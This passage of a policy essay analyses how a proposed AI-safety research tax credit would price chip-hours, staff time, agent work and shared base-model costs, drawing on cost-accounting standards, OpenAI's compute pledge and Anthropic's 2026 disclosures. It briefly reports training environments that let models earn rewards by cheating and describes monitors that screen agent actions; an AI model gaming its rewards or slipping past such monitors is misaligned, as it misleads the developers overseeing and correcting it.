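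The charging rules should also cover failed runs. A job that crashes and restarts from its last saved state repeats some of its work, and the scheduler counts both the original hours and the repeated ones. If a broken chip caused the crash, the lost hours are a cost of operating the cluster and belong in the pool, but if the researcher made a mistake, they are an ordinary cost of her project. The cluster's operators should record the cause of each crash, since they have less to gain from the answer than the researcher does.

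American universities have long charged research grants for shared computers, and the federal rules for doing so would suit a developer's internal price list. A university charges each project for its actual use at set rates. The rates must not discriminate between federally funded work and other work, including the university's own, and may recover only the total cost of the service. The university must adjust them at least every two years, taking earlier over- and undercharges into account. The ban on discrimination would be the most useful part for an AI developer, because it would stop the company from charging its safety team a higher rate than its product team.

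### Who pays for idle chips

Idle chips account for the difference between the hypothetical developer's compute claims of $80 million and $100 million. CAS 418 has no rule specifically for idle chips, but its rule on rates set in advance is relevant.

A contractor may set its internal prices for the year from a forecast, as long as the forecast reflects the costs and activity it expects. In the illustration, a flight department charges $200 an hour and may raise the rate to $240 when conditions change in March. If the year's charges differ materially from the actual cost, the contractor spreads the difference over users in proportion to what they have already paid. Suppose the developer sets its price at $2.50, expecting every chip to be busy, but collects $800 million, which is $200 million less than its costs. Safety paid a tenth of the charges, so it also pays a tenth of the shortfall,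 which raises its bill from $80 million to $100 million. A company that puts its whole cluster into one pool therefore ends the year at the higher figure whichever price it started with.

That result is reasonable when the government only wants each contract to bear its share of a factory's costs, but as the basis for a subsidy it would reward a developer for leaving more of its cluster idle. If other teams cut back and total use fell from 320 million hours to 240 million, the price of a used hour would rise to $4.17. The same safety research would then cost $133 million, and the developer would collect about $8 million more in credit.

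Safety's share of the cost of idle compute should depend on why the machines are idle. Dean and Larsen's category of idle compute includes spare machines that wait to replace broken ones, downtime, and new racks not yet in use. Every job benefits from the spares and is affected by the downtime, so safety can fairly pay its share of both. The new racks are for future work, and this year's safety experiments didn't create the need for them. If they account for half of the 80 million idle hours, the company should bear the $100 million cost of those hours itself and divide the other $900 million by the 320 million used hours. The price is then about $2.81 per hour, and safety's bill is $90 million. Federal grant rules make a similar distinction for universities, which can generally recover the cost of spare capacity that they reasonably expected to need, but not of whole facilities beyond their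 needs.

The size of the dispute depends on how busy the cluster is. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, 7% of compute is idle. At that rate, the hypothetical developer's price per used hour would be $2.69, and the two methods would differ by $6 million instead of $20 million.

Some safety jobs might run only on leftover capacity, starting when no one else wants the chips and stopping as soon as someone does. The company would have paid for those chips anyway, so the jobs add little to its costs except electricity. If a chip and its cooling draw 1.25 kilowatts at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each chip-hour costs 10 cents. At that rate, electricity for all 32 million chip-hours of safety work would cost $3.2 million.

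CAS 418 allows such a price through a special allocation, which the government and the contractor may agree on when one cost objective receives much less benefit than the usual base implies. They take the agreed amount out of the pool and that user's hours out of the base. If half of the safety hours were leftover hours, that half would cost $1.6 million. The other 16 million hours would cost about $53 million at the slightly higher price of $3.28 an hour, for a total of about $54 million.

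| How the developer prices safety's 32m chip-hours | Price per hour | Safety compute | Credit at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover hours, electricity only | $0.10 | $3m | $0.8m |
| Available hours | $2.50 | $80m | $20m |
| Used hours, new racks excluded | $2.81 | $90m | $22.5m |
| Used hours | $3.125 | $100m | $25m |
| Used hours, with customer service missing from the base | $3.68 | $118m | $29m |

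Charging only for electricity on leftover hours would also give the developer a reason to stop making its safety team wait, because a safety job would earn a credit of about 70 or 80 cents an hour in the priority queue but only 2.5 cents if it waited for leftovers. But the discount must be open to every team and must depend on how the scheduler actually treated the job. Otherwise the developer could label its 120 million hours of capabilities research as leftover use, price them at 10 cents each, and spread the remaining $988 million over 200 million hours, which would bring the charge for safety work to $158 million.

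A fair division would charge the cost of capacity to the uses that led the company to buy it. A cluster is large mainly because the biggest training runs need most of it at once and because customers expect quick answers at busy times. Safety jobs with priority should be charged for spares and downtime like other priority jobs, jobs that run on leftover capacity should be charged for electricity, and the developer should cover the rest.

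### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A promise to spend a share of compute on safety needs the same definitions as a claim about what safety work costs. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, July 2023) announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said OpenAI would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to that problem over the next four years. The company called the team its chief bet but expected many teams to contribute.

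Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* in Fortune, that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more in between could ask for "flex" compute. Managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute.

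One source told Kahn that the company had never given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The source offered the last of these as a possible reading of the promise, not as a description of what the team received.

If the hypothetical developer had made this pledge with 400 million chip-hours a year secured, the first reading would require 80 million safety hours a year and the second 20 million. The third, at 1%, would require 4 million a year at first and 68 million in the last year. The developer's actual 32 million hours would break the pledge under the first reading, keep it under the second, and put the company far ahead of schedule under the third. Because "secured to date" ties the pledge to the compute of July 2023, the pledged share of the cluster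 shrinks as the cluster grows. If the cluster doubled every year, 20 million hours would be less than 1% of it by the fourth year.

In 2024, after several US senators asked about the pledge, OpenAI replied that it had committed the compute "to AI safety over a multi-year period". It wrote that the pledge had always covered safety efforts across the company and that OpenAI was still honoring it. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI did expect many teams to contribute, but it dedicated the compute to superintelligence alignment and described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as a separate, existing effort. "AI safety" could cover both. With this broader purpose, no yearly schedule and no published total, nobody outside the company could check whether OpenAI was keeping its word.

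### Safety shares measured since then

Developers have since begun to discuss their safety compute in public, though they seldom give a figure for the whole company. In August 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, in a remark quoted by the blog thezvi. Anthropic went further the next month with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes compute allocation as one of three measures. The company plans to have independent evaluators monitor such figures.

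According to Soni, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12%. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work as capabilities work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally. Dean and Larsen would go further and count work as capabilities work if it advances capabilities at all.

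Journalists disagreed about what Anthropic had measured. In the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that 6 to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", a much narrower activity than safety research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) treated the 12% as the share of research compute used by AI-driven research, in which case it would not measure safety work. The 6% figure is more reliable, but it covers only one week, so it is weak evidence about a year in which large training runs start and finish.

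It is also a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. The choice of denominator can affect the reported share more than anything the safety team does. The hypothetical developer's 32 million safety hours are 8% of its available hours, 10% of its used hours, 12% of all research and training hours, and 21% of research hours if the main training run counts as production. Using the last figure, the developer could announce that it had met a 20% pledge.

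Some proposals would make such shares mandatory. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one from the AI Futures Project that would set minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. In Gan's own model, taking extra safety compute from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, while taking it from capabilities research delays them. The safety percentage alone doesn't show where the compute came from, so a regulator who cared about the pace of development would need the whole breakdown. Calculating a subsidy requires only the total safety hours and their price.

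### Rented and owned machines

The US research credit treats a rented chip differently from an owned one. *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot*, an article in The Tax Adviser by staff of the accounting firm KPMG, traces the rule to 1981, when companies could claim rent on any equipment they used in research. In 1986 Congress limited the claim to computers, which were then so expensive that many small firms could not afford their own. In 1989 the Treasury added the exclusion for primary users and required that someone else own and operate the computer and that it be off the taxpayer's premises. The Treasury has not revised these conditions since.

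A company's own cluster fails the ownership condition, and it does not count as research supplies because the statute excludes depreciable property. A startup that rents chips by the hour in a large public cloud has a better chance of qualifying. A developer that reserves an entire data center risks being its primary user, the problem that led to OpenAI's request to the Treasury. Nobody has defined "primary" for this purpose. Even if it meant using more than half of a machine's time, a cloud customer might not know which servers ran its jobs or who else used them.

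If Congress copied these rules into a safety credit, a developer with its own cluster could claim its researchers' pay but not the compute they use. The hypothetical developer's narrow claim would fall from $116 million to $36 million, and it might then move its safety work to a cloud provider. Suppose the provider charges $4 for a chip-hour that costs the developer $3.125 on its own cluster, and the developer has other uses for the hours it frees. Renting 32 million hours would cost $128 million, or $28 million more than before, and bring in a credit of $32 million. The developer would come out $4 million ahead, and the public would have paid it to use more expensive chips. Researchers would also have to copy unreleased models onto another company's machines, creating another place from which the models could be stolen.

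Equal treatment would remove that incentive. A safety credit could allow the same kinds of cost per chip-hour whether the company owns or rents the chip, with the purchase price of owned machines spread over the years the company expects to use them. The company should also have to charge similar costs in the same way. Under CAS 402, the standard on consistency, a contractor may not charge a cost directly to one project if costs for the same purpose, in like circumstances, are in a pool that the project also helps to pay for. Without such a rule, a developer could charge the safety team's $20 million of cloud rent directly to safety and put $200 million of rent for capabilities research into the common pool. If safety paid a tenth of the pool, it would bear $20 million of the capabilities rent on top of its own.

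Spreading the purchase price of chips over several years also matters. If a company wrote off its chips in the year it bought them and the proposed credit followed its accounts, its safety research would appear to cost several times as much that year as the next. The company could then meet the credit's requirement to spend more than the year before simply by buying hardware.

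## Dividing the time of people who do both kinds of work

Software logs every job on a cluster, but there is no comparable record of how staff spend their time. The hypothetical developer has 60 dedicated safety staff and another 100 people, who together cost $60 million a year and spend 40% of their time on safety. To arrive at that 40%, the company can go by the team people belong to, have them record their time as they work, ask them for an estimate every few months, or set a fixed fraction for each kind of job.

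### Four ways to charge for staff

Classifying staff by team takes almost no work, because the personnel system already lists everyone's department. Outsiders can check the result too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists researcher headcount among the easiest figures to collect or to estimate from public sources. But headcount by team leaves out all 100 mixed staff. Anthropic expects many of the goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* to need people from many departments, so the omission could be large. The developer could also inflate its figures by moving the 100 into its safety department without changing their work, which would raise the staff spending it claims for safety from $36 million to $96 million. An auditor could detect this from the code those staff changed and the accounts their cluster jobs ran under.

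Time records are more precise and cost more. If each of the 100 spent five minutes a day on a timesheet, the company would lose about 18 hours per person a year. At $300 an hour ($600,000 divided by 2,000 hours), that time would cost about $550,000 in total, compared with a credit of $6 million on the pay that the records support. The records also need the right categories. An illustration in *Cost Accounting Standards* explains that under CAS 401, the standard on consistency between estimates and records, a contractor that estimates engineering labor by function can't record it all in one account. Likewise, a developer that forecasts safety labor in its project plans should have to record it separately.

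Auditors call it labor mischarging when an employee's hours go to a contract she didn't work on. Pentagon auditors look for it by visiting contractors unannounced, asking employees what they are working on and comparing the answers with their timesheets. Late corrections are also a warning sign. With a safety credit, an auditor might check whether a company about to fall short of the previous year's spending moved many hours into safety accounts in December. Surprise visits can expose false timesheets, but they can't settle how to book a meeting about a training method that makes a model both more capable and easier to control.

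American universities have long relied on periodic estimates of how people divide their work, a practice known as effort reporting. After a term or a year, a professor or someone who knows her work confirms what percentage of her effort went to each federal grant. Federal grant rules require salary charges to reflect the work actually done, though a university may charge budgeted amounts in the meantime if it corrects them later. The rules also accept that teaching, research and administration are often too mixed to measure precisely.

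Estimates take a few minutes per person, but they depend on memory and leave little for an auditor to check. Percentages that match the budget exactly every term are suspicious, and so is a sudden rise when a subsidy begins. If the hypothetical developer's mixed staff reported 50% instead of 40%, the claim would grow by $6 million without any single answer looking implausible. Even honest answers may be wrong. When 130 Anthropic employees estimated how much AI had raised their output, their median answer was fourfold, and The Decoder noted that people tend to overestimate such gains. This is only indirect evidence, because hours are easier to estimate than productivity.

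A company can assign each role a fixed safety fraction by studying the job once and applying the result to everyone who holds it. For example, 30% of the time of an engineer who builds training environments might count as safety work. Employees don't file individual time reports, so there are none to falsify, but the company can still inflate its safety share by moving people into job titles with high fractions or doing the study in an unusually safety-heavy month. The fraction also goes out of date without anyone noticing.

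Random sampling would help estimate how mixed staff divide their time between safety and capabilities work. Some American states use it for caseworkers who serve several federal programs, sending them messages at random moments to ask what they are doing. If the developer collected ten answers a year from each of its 100 mixed staff, and 40% of the 1,000 answers were "safety", the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, equivalent to $1.8 million of pay or $450,000 of credit. Staff could still give the convenient answer, but an auditor could compare it with the code and cluster jobs from the same hour. For a large mixed group, this seems a better trade-off than daily timesheets, although it provides little information about any one person.

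### The jump at 80%

According to the IRS's *Qualified research expenses*, a company claiming the US research credit multiplies an employee's wages for the year by the share of her working time actually spent on qualified research, unless it can show that another method is more appropriate. But if research accounts for "substantially all" of her work, which the regulation defines as at least 80% of her wages, all her wages count.

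The rule can even override an explicit exclusion. Research done outside the United States doesn't qualify for the credit, so a company has to divide the pay of a scientist who works partly in an American laboratory and partly at a test station in Antarctica. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, makes an exception where the 80% rule applies. A scientist who spent 85% of her year on qualified research in the American laboratory would count in full, including her time in Antarctica. (The eCFR also contains a separate 80% test, which asks whether enough of the research activity amounts to experimentation. It has nothing to do with anyone's pay.)

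If the hypothetical developer's 100 mixed staff each spent 79% of their time on safety, the developer could claim $47.4 million of their $60 million under a credit with this rule. At 80%, it could claim the whole $60 million. The extra percentage point represents $600,000 of work but adds $12.6 million to the claim and $3.15 million to the credit. For each person, about 20 more hours of safety work a year would add $31,500 to the credit.

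A company could also gain from the rule by rearranging work. The 100 people spend 40% of their time on safety, which adds $24 million to the claim. If 50 of them did all of that work, at 80% of their time each, the company would claim $30 million for the same work. Rearranging can't inflate a claim by more than a quarter, since the worst case counts 80% as 100%. But the rule only rounds up, so a person who spends 15% of her time on safety still counts for 15%, where a symmetrical rule would count her as zero.

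The rule spares companies from tracking every small interruption in a researcher's year, which is useful for the 60 dedicated staff, but it works poorly for people near the 80% threshold. An auditor who found many people at 80 to 82% and almost nobody at 75 to 79% would have good reason to read the timesheets more closely. If a safety credit counted only the recorded percentage of each person's time, nobody would have a reason to aim for the threshold.

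### Managers and infrastructure engineers

The IRS regulation counts first-line managers, who directly supervise people doing research, but not the managers above them, even if they are research scientists. At an AI developer, the leader of an interpretability team would count. The head of the safety department, who manages the team leaders, would not count even if she worked only on safety, and her pay would become overhead. The line is arbitrary but easy to check on an organization chart, and it excludes executives who could claim to have spent time on almost any project.

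The IRS classifies support staff by task, not department. A machinist who makes a part for an experimental model and a laboratory worker who cleans the equipment both count as directly supporting research. A janitor who cleans the laboratory doesn't, nor does a payroll clerk, even one in the research department.

An infrastructure engineer can do both direct work and overhead in the same week. Building an isolated test environment for a safety experiment is closer to direct work, while repairing the scheduler for the whole cluster is closer to overhead. The company could use request tickets to separate the two, since most infrastructure teams already log who asked for what. It would also have to check whether the price of a chip-hour includes the salaries of the people who run the cluster. If it does, the safety team already pays for part of the engineer's time through its compute bill, and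 charging the team directly for the same hours would count them twice.

### When stock outweighs salary

To turn a share of someone's time into a cost, a company has to decide which pay to count. Wages for the research tax credit include bonuses and certain proceeds from stock options, according to Swanson Reed, a firm that prepares research credit claims, and the law sets no upper limit on them. Tax advisers at KPMG write in Bloomberg Government's *Can Soaring Tech Salaries Still Qualify for R&D Tax Credits?* (2026) that pay for elite engineers has reached seven and even nine figures. They report that tax examiners now ask whether a "Chief AI Scientist" runs experiments or mostly recruits and plans strategy, and how a company divides a multi-year stock grant between research and other duties.

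If a researcher with a salary of $500,000 receives $19.5 million of stock in one year and spends 40% of her time on safety, she accounts for $8 million of the claim. That is more than the cost of 13 full-time safety staff at the developer's average. An error of five percentage points in her timesheet would change the claim by $1 million. If a company has a few such people, small errors in their hours could outweigh the accuracy gained from keeping careful records for everybody else.

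The date of the payment also matters. Stock often reflects several years of work, and a researcher might spend three of them on capabilities and then join the safety team just before she receives it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* describes a larger version of the problem, based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October for its planned stock market listing. Anthropic grants employees restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that all depend on the listing and mostly require four years of service. The company therefore recorded no expense for the units while employees were earning them. If it had completed the listing on June 30, 2026, it would have recorded $2.9 billion that day.

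If a safety credit followed those accounts, a company's safety spending would jump in the year of its listing without any new research. The company would pass the test of spending more than the previous year, and might fail it a year later. The credit could prevent this jump by valuing each grant on the day the company awards it and spreading that value over the years of service. Using an average rate for each grade of staff would also limit the claim for very highly paid researchers. At a rate of $600,000, the researcher above would add $240,000 to the claim instead of $8 million. The company would recover less of what it spends on its highest-paid staff, but much of their pay reflects competition between developers for the same few people, which a safety subsidy has no reason to fund.

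### Anthropic's reassigned engineers

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses. The company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

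Whether the 150 engineers were safety staff for those months depends on the definition. The credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation covers AI security and data privacy. Reliability work that keeps a service running wouldn't qualify, but work on fail-safe mechanisms would. When Anthropic published a measurement of its own safety compute that September, it gave alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). None of these describes the work the engineers moved to.

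The charging method matters as much as the definition. Assume for illustration that 60 of the engineers worked on security, 30 on privacy and 60 on reliability, each for three months at the hypothetical developer's average pay. Together they would be paid $22.5 million.

| Method | Who counts | Amount charged to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent team | Nobody, since all 150 belong to product teams | $0 |
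| Temporary team | All 150, for three months | $22.5m |
| Time records | The 90 on security and privacy, for three months | $13.5m |
| Fixed 5% for product engineers | All 150, for 5% of the year | $4.5m |

The 80% rule wouldn't change any of these figures, because three months is only a quarter of the year. Time records give the most sensible answer. To help confirm it, an auditor could use the exit criteria, which show when each team's temporary work was supposed to end.

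Work that Anthropic did the same spring is harder to classify. Anthropic trains models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in a training environment and earns rewards for completing them. For about a month, it froze changes to these environments and asked the engineers who owned them to test and fix them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, including some that let a model earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic believes that such cheating contributes to dangerous behavior, but an environment that works properly also trains a more useful product. The engineers stayed in the same teams and jobs, so the work would show up only in a record of their time. Someone would still have to decide whether to charge that time to safety or to the product. Under a rule that treats the costs of a particular training run as product costs, most of the repairs would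 count as product work, while research on detecting cheating could be a separate safety project.

### When agents do the research

Roughly 30,000 AI agents run on Anthropic's main internal platform, and they have no salaries or timesheets. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises.

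Labor cost is a fair measure of effort when people do most of a project's work. When agents do most of it, a person's hours mainly reflect where she has to check their work. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose a researcher supervises 20 agents, each using $100,000 of chip time a year. Sixteen build training tools and four run safety experiments, but the experiments are hard to check and take up half her day. The safety work costs $300,000 for half her pay and $400,000 for chip time. If the company split the agents' costs in proportion to her hours, it would charge safety $1 million for chip time.

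The error can also go the other way. In a safety project that Anthropic described in June 2026, agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. gentic.news, a secondary source, puts the agents' cost at about $18,000. Two people at the hypothetical developer's average pay cost about $23,000 a week. A claim based on salaries would include the researchers' week but omit almost all of the agents' more successful work. The existing research credit has this bias because it covers wages but not chips that a company owns. A developer that replaced safety researchers with agents on its own cluster would therefore have a smaller claim.

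Counting agents instead of people wouldn't help, because a company can give a task to one agent or split it among ten, and some agents spend much of their time waiting. A good cluster log already records each run's account, chip time and the person or agent that started it. The log would be more useful if it also recorded the model and the hours people spent directing and reviewing the run. The company could then charge the chip time at the cluster's ordinary price and each person's hours to the project she was reviewing.

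Much of this information already exists. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that every action by Anthropic's agents passes through a monitor before it takes effect, and that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave far more extensive logs than people do, and that it is feasible to monitor agents continuously, though most employees would find such monitoring unacceptable.

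But an agent will use whatever account code its instructions contain, so one false line could mislabel thousands of runs. An auditor could find that line in the log if she knew where to look, but she couldn't read everything. Anthropic's second monitoring system, which reviews actions afterward, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and only about 50 reach a human. Sorting agent work by purpose on that scale would require AI, and according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. Having people read a random sample of runs in full would give the auditor an independent check.

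The experience of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests that nobody can yet reliably convert agent work into the number of researchers it replaces, as keeping the old labor-based rules would require. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and believed that AI accounted for much of the difference, but it also reported disagreement within its team, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. A subsidy can avoid this conversion by paying a share of what the chips and the people cost.

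## Dividing the cost of a base model that serves both purposes

A cluster log shows who used the chips, and a sample of staff time shows roughly what people worked on, but neither can show how much of a base model to attribute to safety research. All 120 million chip-hours of the hypothetical developer's $375 million training run adjusted the same weights (the numbers that make up the model), and every customer question and safety experiment uses all of them, so a more detailed log wouldn't help.

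An accountant can instead compare the run with others that the developer might have chosen. Suppose its engineers estimate that a model for products alone would have cost $365 million, because the last $10 million went on extra training material that the safety team had asked for. They also estimate that safety research alone could have used a smaller model costing $45 million. With c for cost, P for products and S for safety:

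- c(P) = $365m
- c(S) = $45m
- c(P, S) = $375m

The incremental cost of safety is c(P, S) − c(P), or $10 million. The incremental cost of products is c(P, S) − c(S), or $330 million. These add up to $340 million, and the dispute is over how to divide the remaining $35 million of the total cost.

### A floor and a ceiling

In 1975 the economist Gerald Faulhaber published a definition of cross-subsidy that regulators of public utilities still cite. Under it, each use should be charged at least its incremental cost, so that other uses don't cover costs they didn't cause, and at most its stand-alone cost, since above that a separate model would be cheaper. For the base model, safety should therefore be charged between $10 million and $45 million, and products between $330 million and $365 million.

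Young (1985) explains in *Cost Allocation* that the two tests are equivalent if the charges add up to the total. If safety is charged more than $45 million, products must be charged less than $330 million. According to *Maximizing US Postal Service Profits from Competitive Products*, the US postal regulator can use either test to check whether the Postal Service's monopoly products subsidize its competitive ones. With three or more uses, the tests also have to hold for every group of uses. Faulhaber (2005) complained in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* that people often misunderstood and misapplied both tests.

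The broad claim fails because it allocates $60 million to safety, which is $15 million above the ceiling. That figure is 16% of the model's cost, based on safety's share of later chip-hours. It would leave only $315 million for products, although the model cost $330 million more than the one needed for safety. A 25% credit on the $15 million excess would put $3.75 million of public money toward the product's share.

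Dividing a joint cost by a simple proportion often charges one participant more than it would pay alone. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) studied 18 Swedish municipalities, combined into six groups, that could share a water system costing an estimated 83.8 million kronor. Dividing that cost by population would have charged the group around Malmö 34.2 million, although it could have supplied itself for 20.8 million, because Malmö had many people but also a cheap source of water. Dividing a base model's cost by chip-hours likewise ignores that the developer's safety team, which runs many experiments, could have managed with a cheaper model. Regulators have also divided common costs by revenue or by directly attributable cost. *An Analysis of Fully Distributed Cost Pricing in Regulated Industries* (Braeutigam, 1980) examined the economic inefficiency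 of these rules and of division by output.

### Separable costs and remaining benefits

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government corporation, built dams that controlled floods, improved navigation and generated electricity. According to *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, the 1933 Act that created the TVA required it to divide the cost of its first projects among their purposes. The TVA said it did this by judgment rather than by any one formula. J. S. Ransmeier, who studied the allocations in 1942, compared this to a "trance method", but found that the TVA had used a formula and then rounded the results. Engineers later refined that formula into the method of separable costs and remaining benefits, which became standard for multipurpose dams.

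Each purpose first pays its separable cost, which is another name for its incremental cost. The engineers then work out how much more it could pay before it would do better alone. That amount is its remaining benefit, and they divide the rest of the bill in proportion to it:

charge = separable cost + (remaining benefit ÷ all remaining benefits) × (total cost − all separable costs)

Safety's separable cost is $10 million, and its remaining benefit is $45 million minus $10 million, or $35 million. For products, the remaining benefit is $365 million minus $330 million, also $35 million. The two uses therefore split the undivided $35 million equally, and safety pays $10 million plus $17.5 million, or $27.5 million. With only two uses, the remaining benefits are always equal, because each is the amount that sharing saves.

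The full version of the method also caps each purpose's stand-alone cost at what the purpose is worth, since nobody would pay $45 million for something worth $20 million. If the developer valued a model for safety research at only $20 million, safety's remaining benefit would drop to $10 million and its charge to about $17.8 million. The cap makes sense for a dam, but a safety subsidy exists because developers undervalue safety research, and the cap would give a smaller credit to a developer that valued it less. A credit that used this method would have to drop the cap or count the benefit to the public.

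The method can also lower one purpose's charge even when a project goes over budget. In one of Young's examples, based on TVA figures, a $3 million overrun raises the charges for navigation and flood control but lowers the charge for power by $169,000. This happens because the overrun increases every purpose's separable cost, which leaves less to divide, and power had been charged the largest share of that remainder.

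### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published another method in 1953. If the users joined the project one at a time, each would pay whatever it added to the cost. A user's share is the average of that payment over every order in which they could join. Safety would pay $45 million if it joined first and $10 million if it joined after products, so its share is $27.5 million, the same as under separable costs and remaining benefits. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalls proposing in 1962 that accountants adopt Shapley's principles.

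The methods part when there are three users. Suppose the developer separates capabilities research (R) from its products. Its engineers now need seven estimates, three of them the same as before:

- c(S) = $45m
- c(P) = $340m
- c(R) = $200m
- c(P, R) = $365m
- c(P, S) = $355m
- c(R, S) = $215m
- c(P, R, S) = $375m

Three users can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | Safety adds | Products add | Capabilities research adds |
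|---|---|---|---|
| S, P, R | $45m | $310m | $20m |
| S, R, P | $45m | $160m | $170m |
| P, S, R | $15m | $340m | $20m |
| P, R, S | $10m | $340m | $25m |
| R, S, P | $15m | $160m | $200m |
| R, P, S | $10m | $165m | $200m |
| Average (Shapley value) | $23.3m | $245.8m | $105.8m |

For any number of users n, a user's share of the cost is a weighted sum of what the user adds to the cost of each group that includes them. The weight is the fraction of orders in which the group's other members all join first and the user joins next. For a group of t users, this is (t − 1)! × (n − t)! ÷ n!, where 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. Safety's $23.3 million is therefore the sum of a third of $45 million, a sixth of $15 million counted twice, and a third of $10 million.

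On the same estimates, the separable costs-remaining benefits method would charge safety $26.4 million. The separable costs are $10 million for safety, $160 million for products and $20 million for capabilities research, which leaves $185 million to divide in proportion to remaining benefits. Safety has $35 million of the $395 million in remaining benefits, so it pays $16.4 million on top of its separable $10 million. The method doesn't account for the cost of adding safety to products alone or to capabilities research alone, which is only $15 million in either case.

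The gap can be small in practice. These are the results of both methods on Young's original TVA figures, in millions of dollars:

| | Stand-alone cost | Incremental cost | Separable costs and remaining benefits | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 163.5 | 45.2 | 117.5 | 117.8 |
| Flood control | 140.8 | 33.8 | 99.2 | 100.8 |
| Power | 250.1 | 111.0 | 196.0 | 194.0 |

The choice of users can matter more than the choice of formula. Separating capabilities research from products lowered safety's Shapley share from $27.5 million to $23.3 million, although the developer trained the same model. Dividing the safety department raises its share. If two safety teams could share the same $45 million model, and the developer counted them as separate users alongside a single commercial user, together they would pay $33.3 million, and ten such teams would pay $41.8 million. Young raises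 the same problem with a mathematician on a lecture tour who gives three lectures in Boston, two in New York and one in Chicago. His airfare could be divided among three sponsors or six lectures, and the formula doesn't determine which. The rules for a safety credit would have to specify the users in advance and count safety as one of them.

The Shapley value divides an overrun equally among the users if the other cost estimates stay the same. Young and colleagues question this, because the users may have very different stakes in the project. If the developer's training run cost $20 million more than planned, safety would bear $10 million of it, though its share of the original cost was 7%. But if whatever caused the overrun would also have added $20 million to the cost of a model for products alone, c(P) should rise too, and safety's share would stay at $27.5 million. Dividing an overrun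 therefore requires a revised estimate of c(P), the cost of a model that was never trained.

### Whether every division is arbitrary

The accounting scholar Arthur Thomas argued in 1969 and 1974 that divisions of joint costs are arbitrary and "incorrigible", meaning that no fact outside the accounts can confirm or refute them. *Financial Cost Allocations* (Callen, 1977) summarizes his reasoning that when several assets produce revenue together, no particular part of it comes from any one of them, so any way of matching costs to revenue is as good as another. An auditor can check that the base model cost $375 million, but no observation could show that safety's share was $27.5 million rather than $10 million or $45 million.

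Economists object for a different reason. George Stigler warned that it is irrational to let an allocation of common costs affect how much a firm produces, since a product is worth making if its price covers its marginal cost. The subtitle of *How Arbitrary Is 'Arbitrary'?* (Baumol, Koehn and Willig, 1987) refers to the "deserved demise" of full cost allocation. Companies have mostly ignored such advice. In a 1981 survey of 123 large American firms, more than 80% charged common costs to their divisions, most often to remind managers that those costs existed. An earlier study of six firms found that changing the allocation method could change which divisions appeared to perform best.

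Defenders of allocation reply that a few reasonable principles can narrow the choice to one method. Callen uses three, stated for a firm that invests in several projects:

- A project that doesn't interact with the rest of the firm bears only its own costs.
- Two projects that don't interact with each other bear, together, the sum of what each would bear separately.
- Projects with identical costs and revenues bear identical charges.

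Only the Shapley value satisfies all of them. Young reports a similar proof and a second one, which shows that the Shapley value is the only method that never raises a user's charge when the amounts that user adds to cost have all stayed the same or fallen. For goods that come in varying quantities, *Allocation of Shared Costs* (Billera and Heath, 1982) shows that exactly one procedure has four desirable properties.

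These proofs show that a division need not be arbitrary, because anyone who accepts the principles has to accept the resulting number. They don't meet Thomas's objection, though. He asked for a fact that could prove an allocation wrong, whereas Callen offers the only method consistent with certain principles. Other principles lead to other methods. One pair leads only to the nucleolus, which makes the worst-off group of users as well off as possible. Young also proves that with five or more users, no method can always pass the floor and ceiling tests for every group and also never lower a user's charge when costs rise for a group that includes that user. Grinyer and Kouhy, writing decades after Callen in *Matching and incorrigibility*, still describe the allocation question as unresolved.

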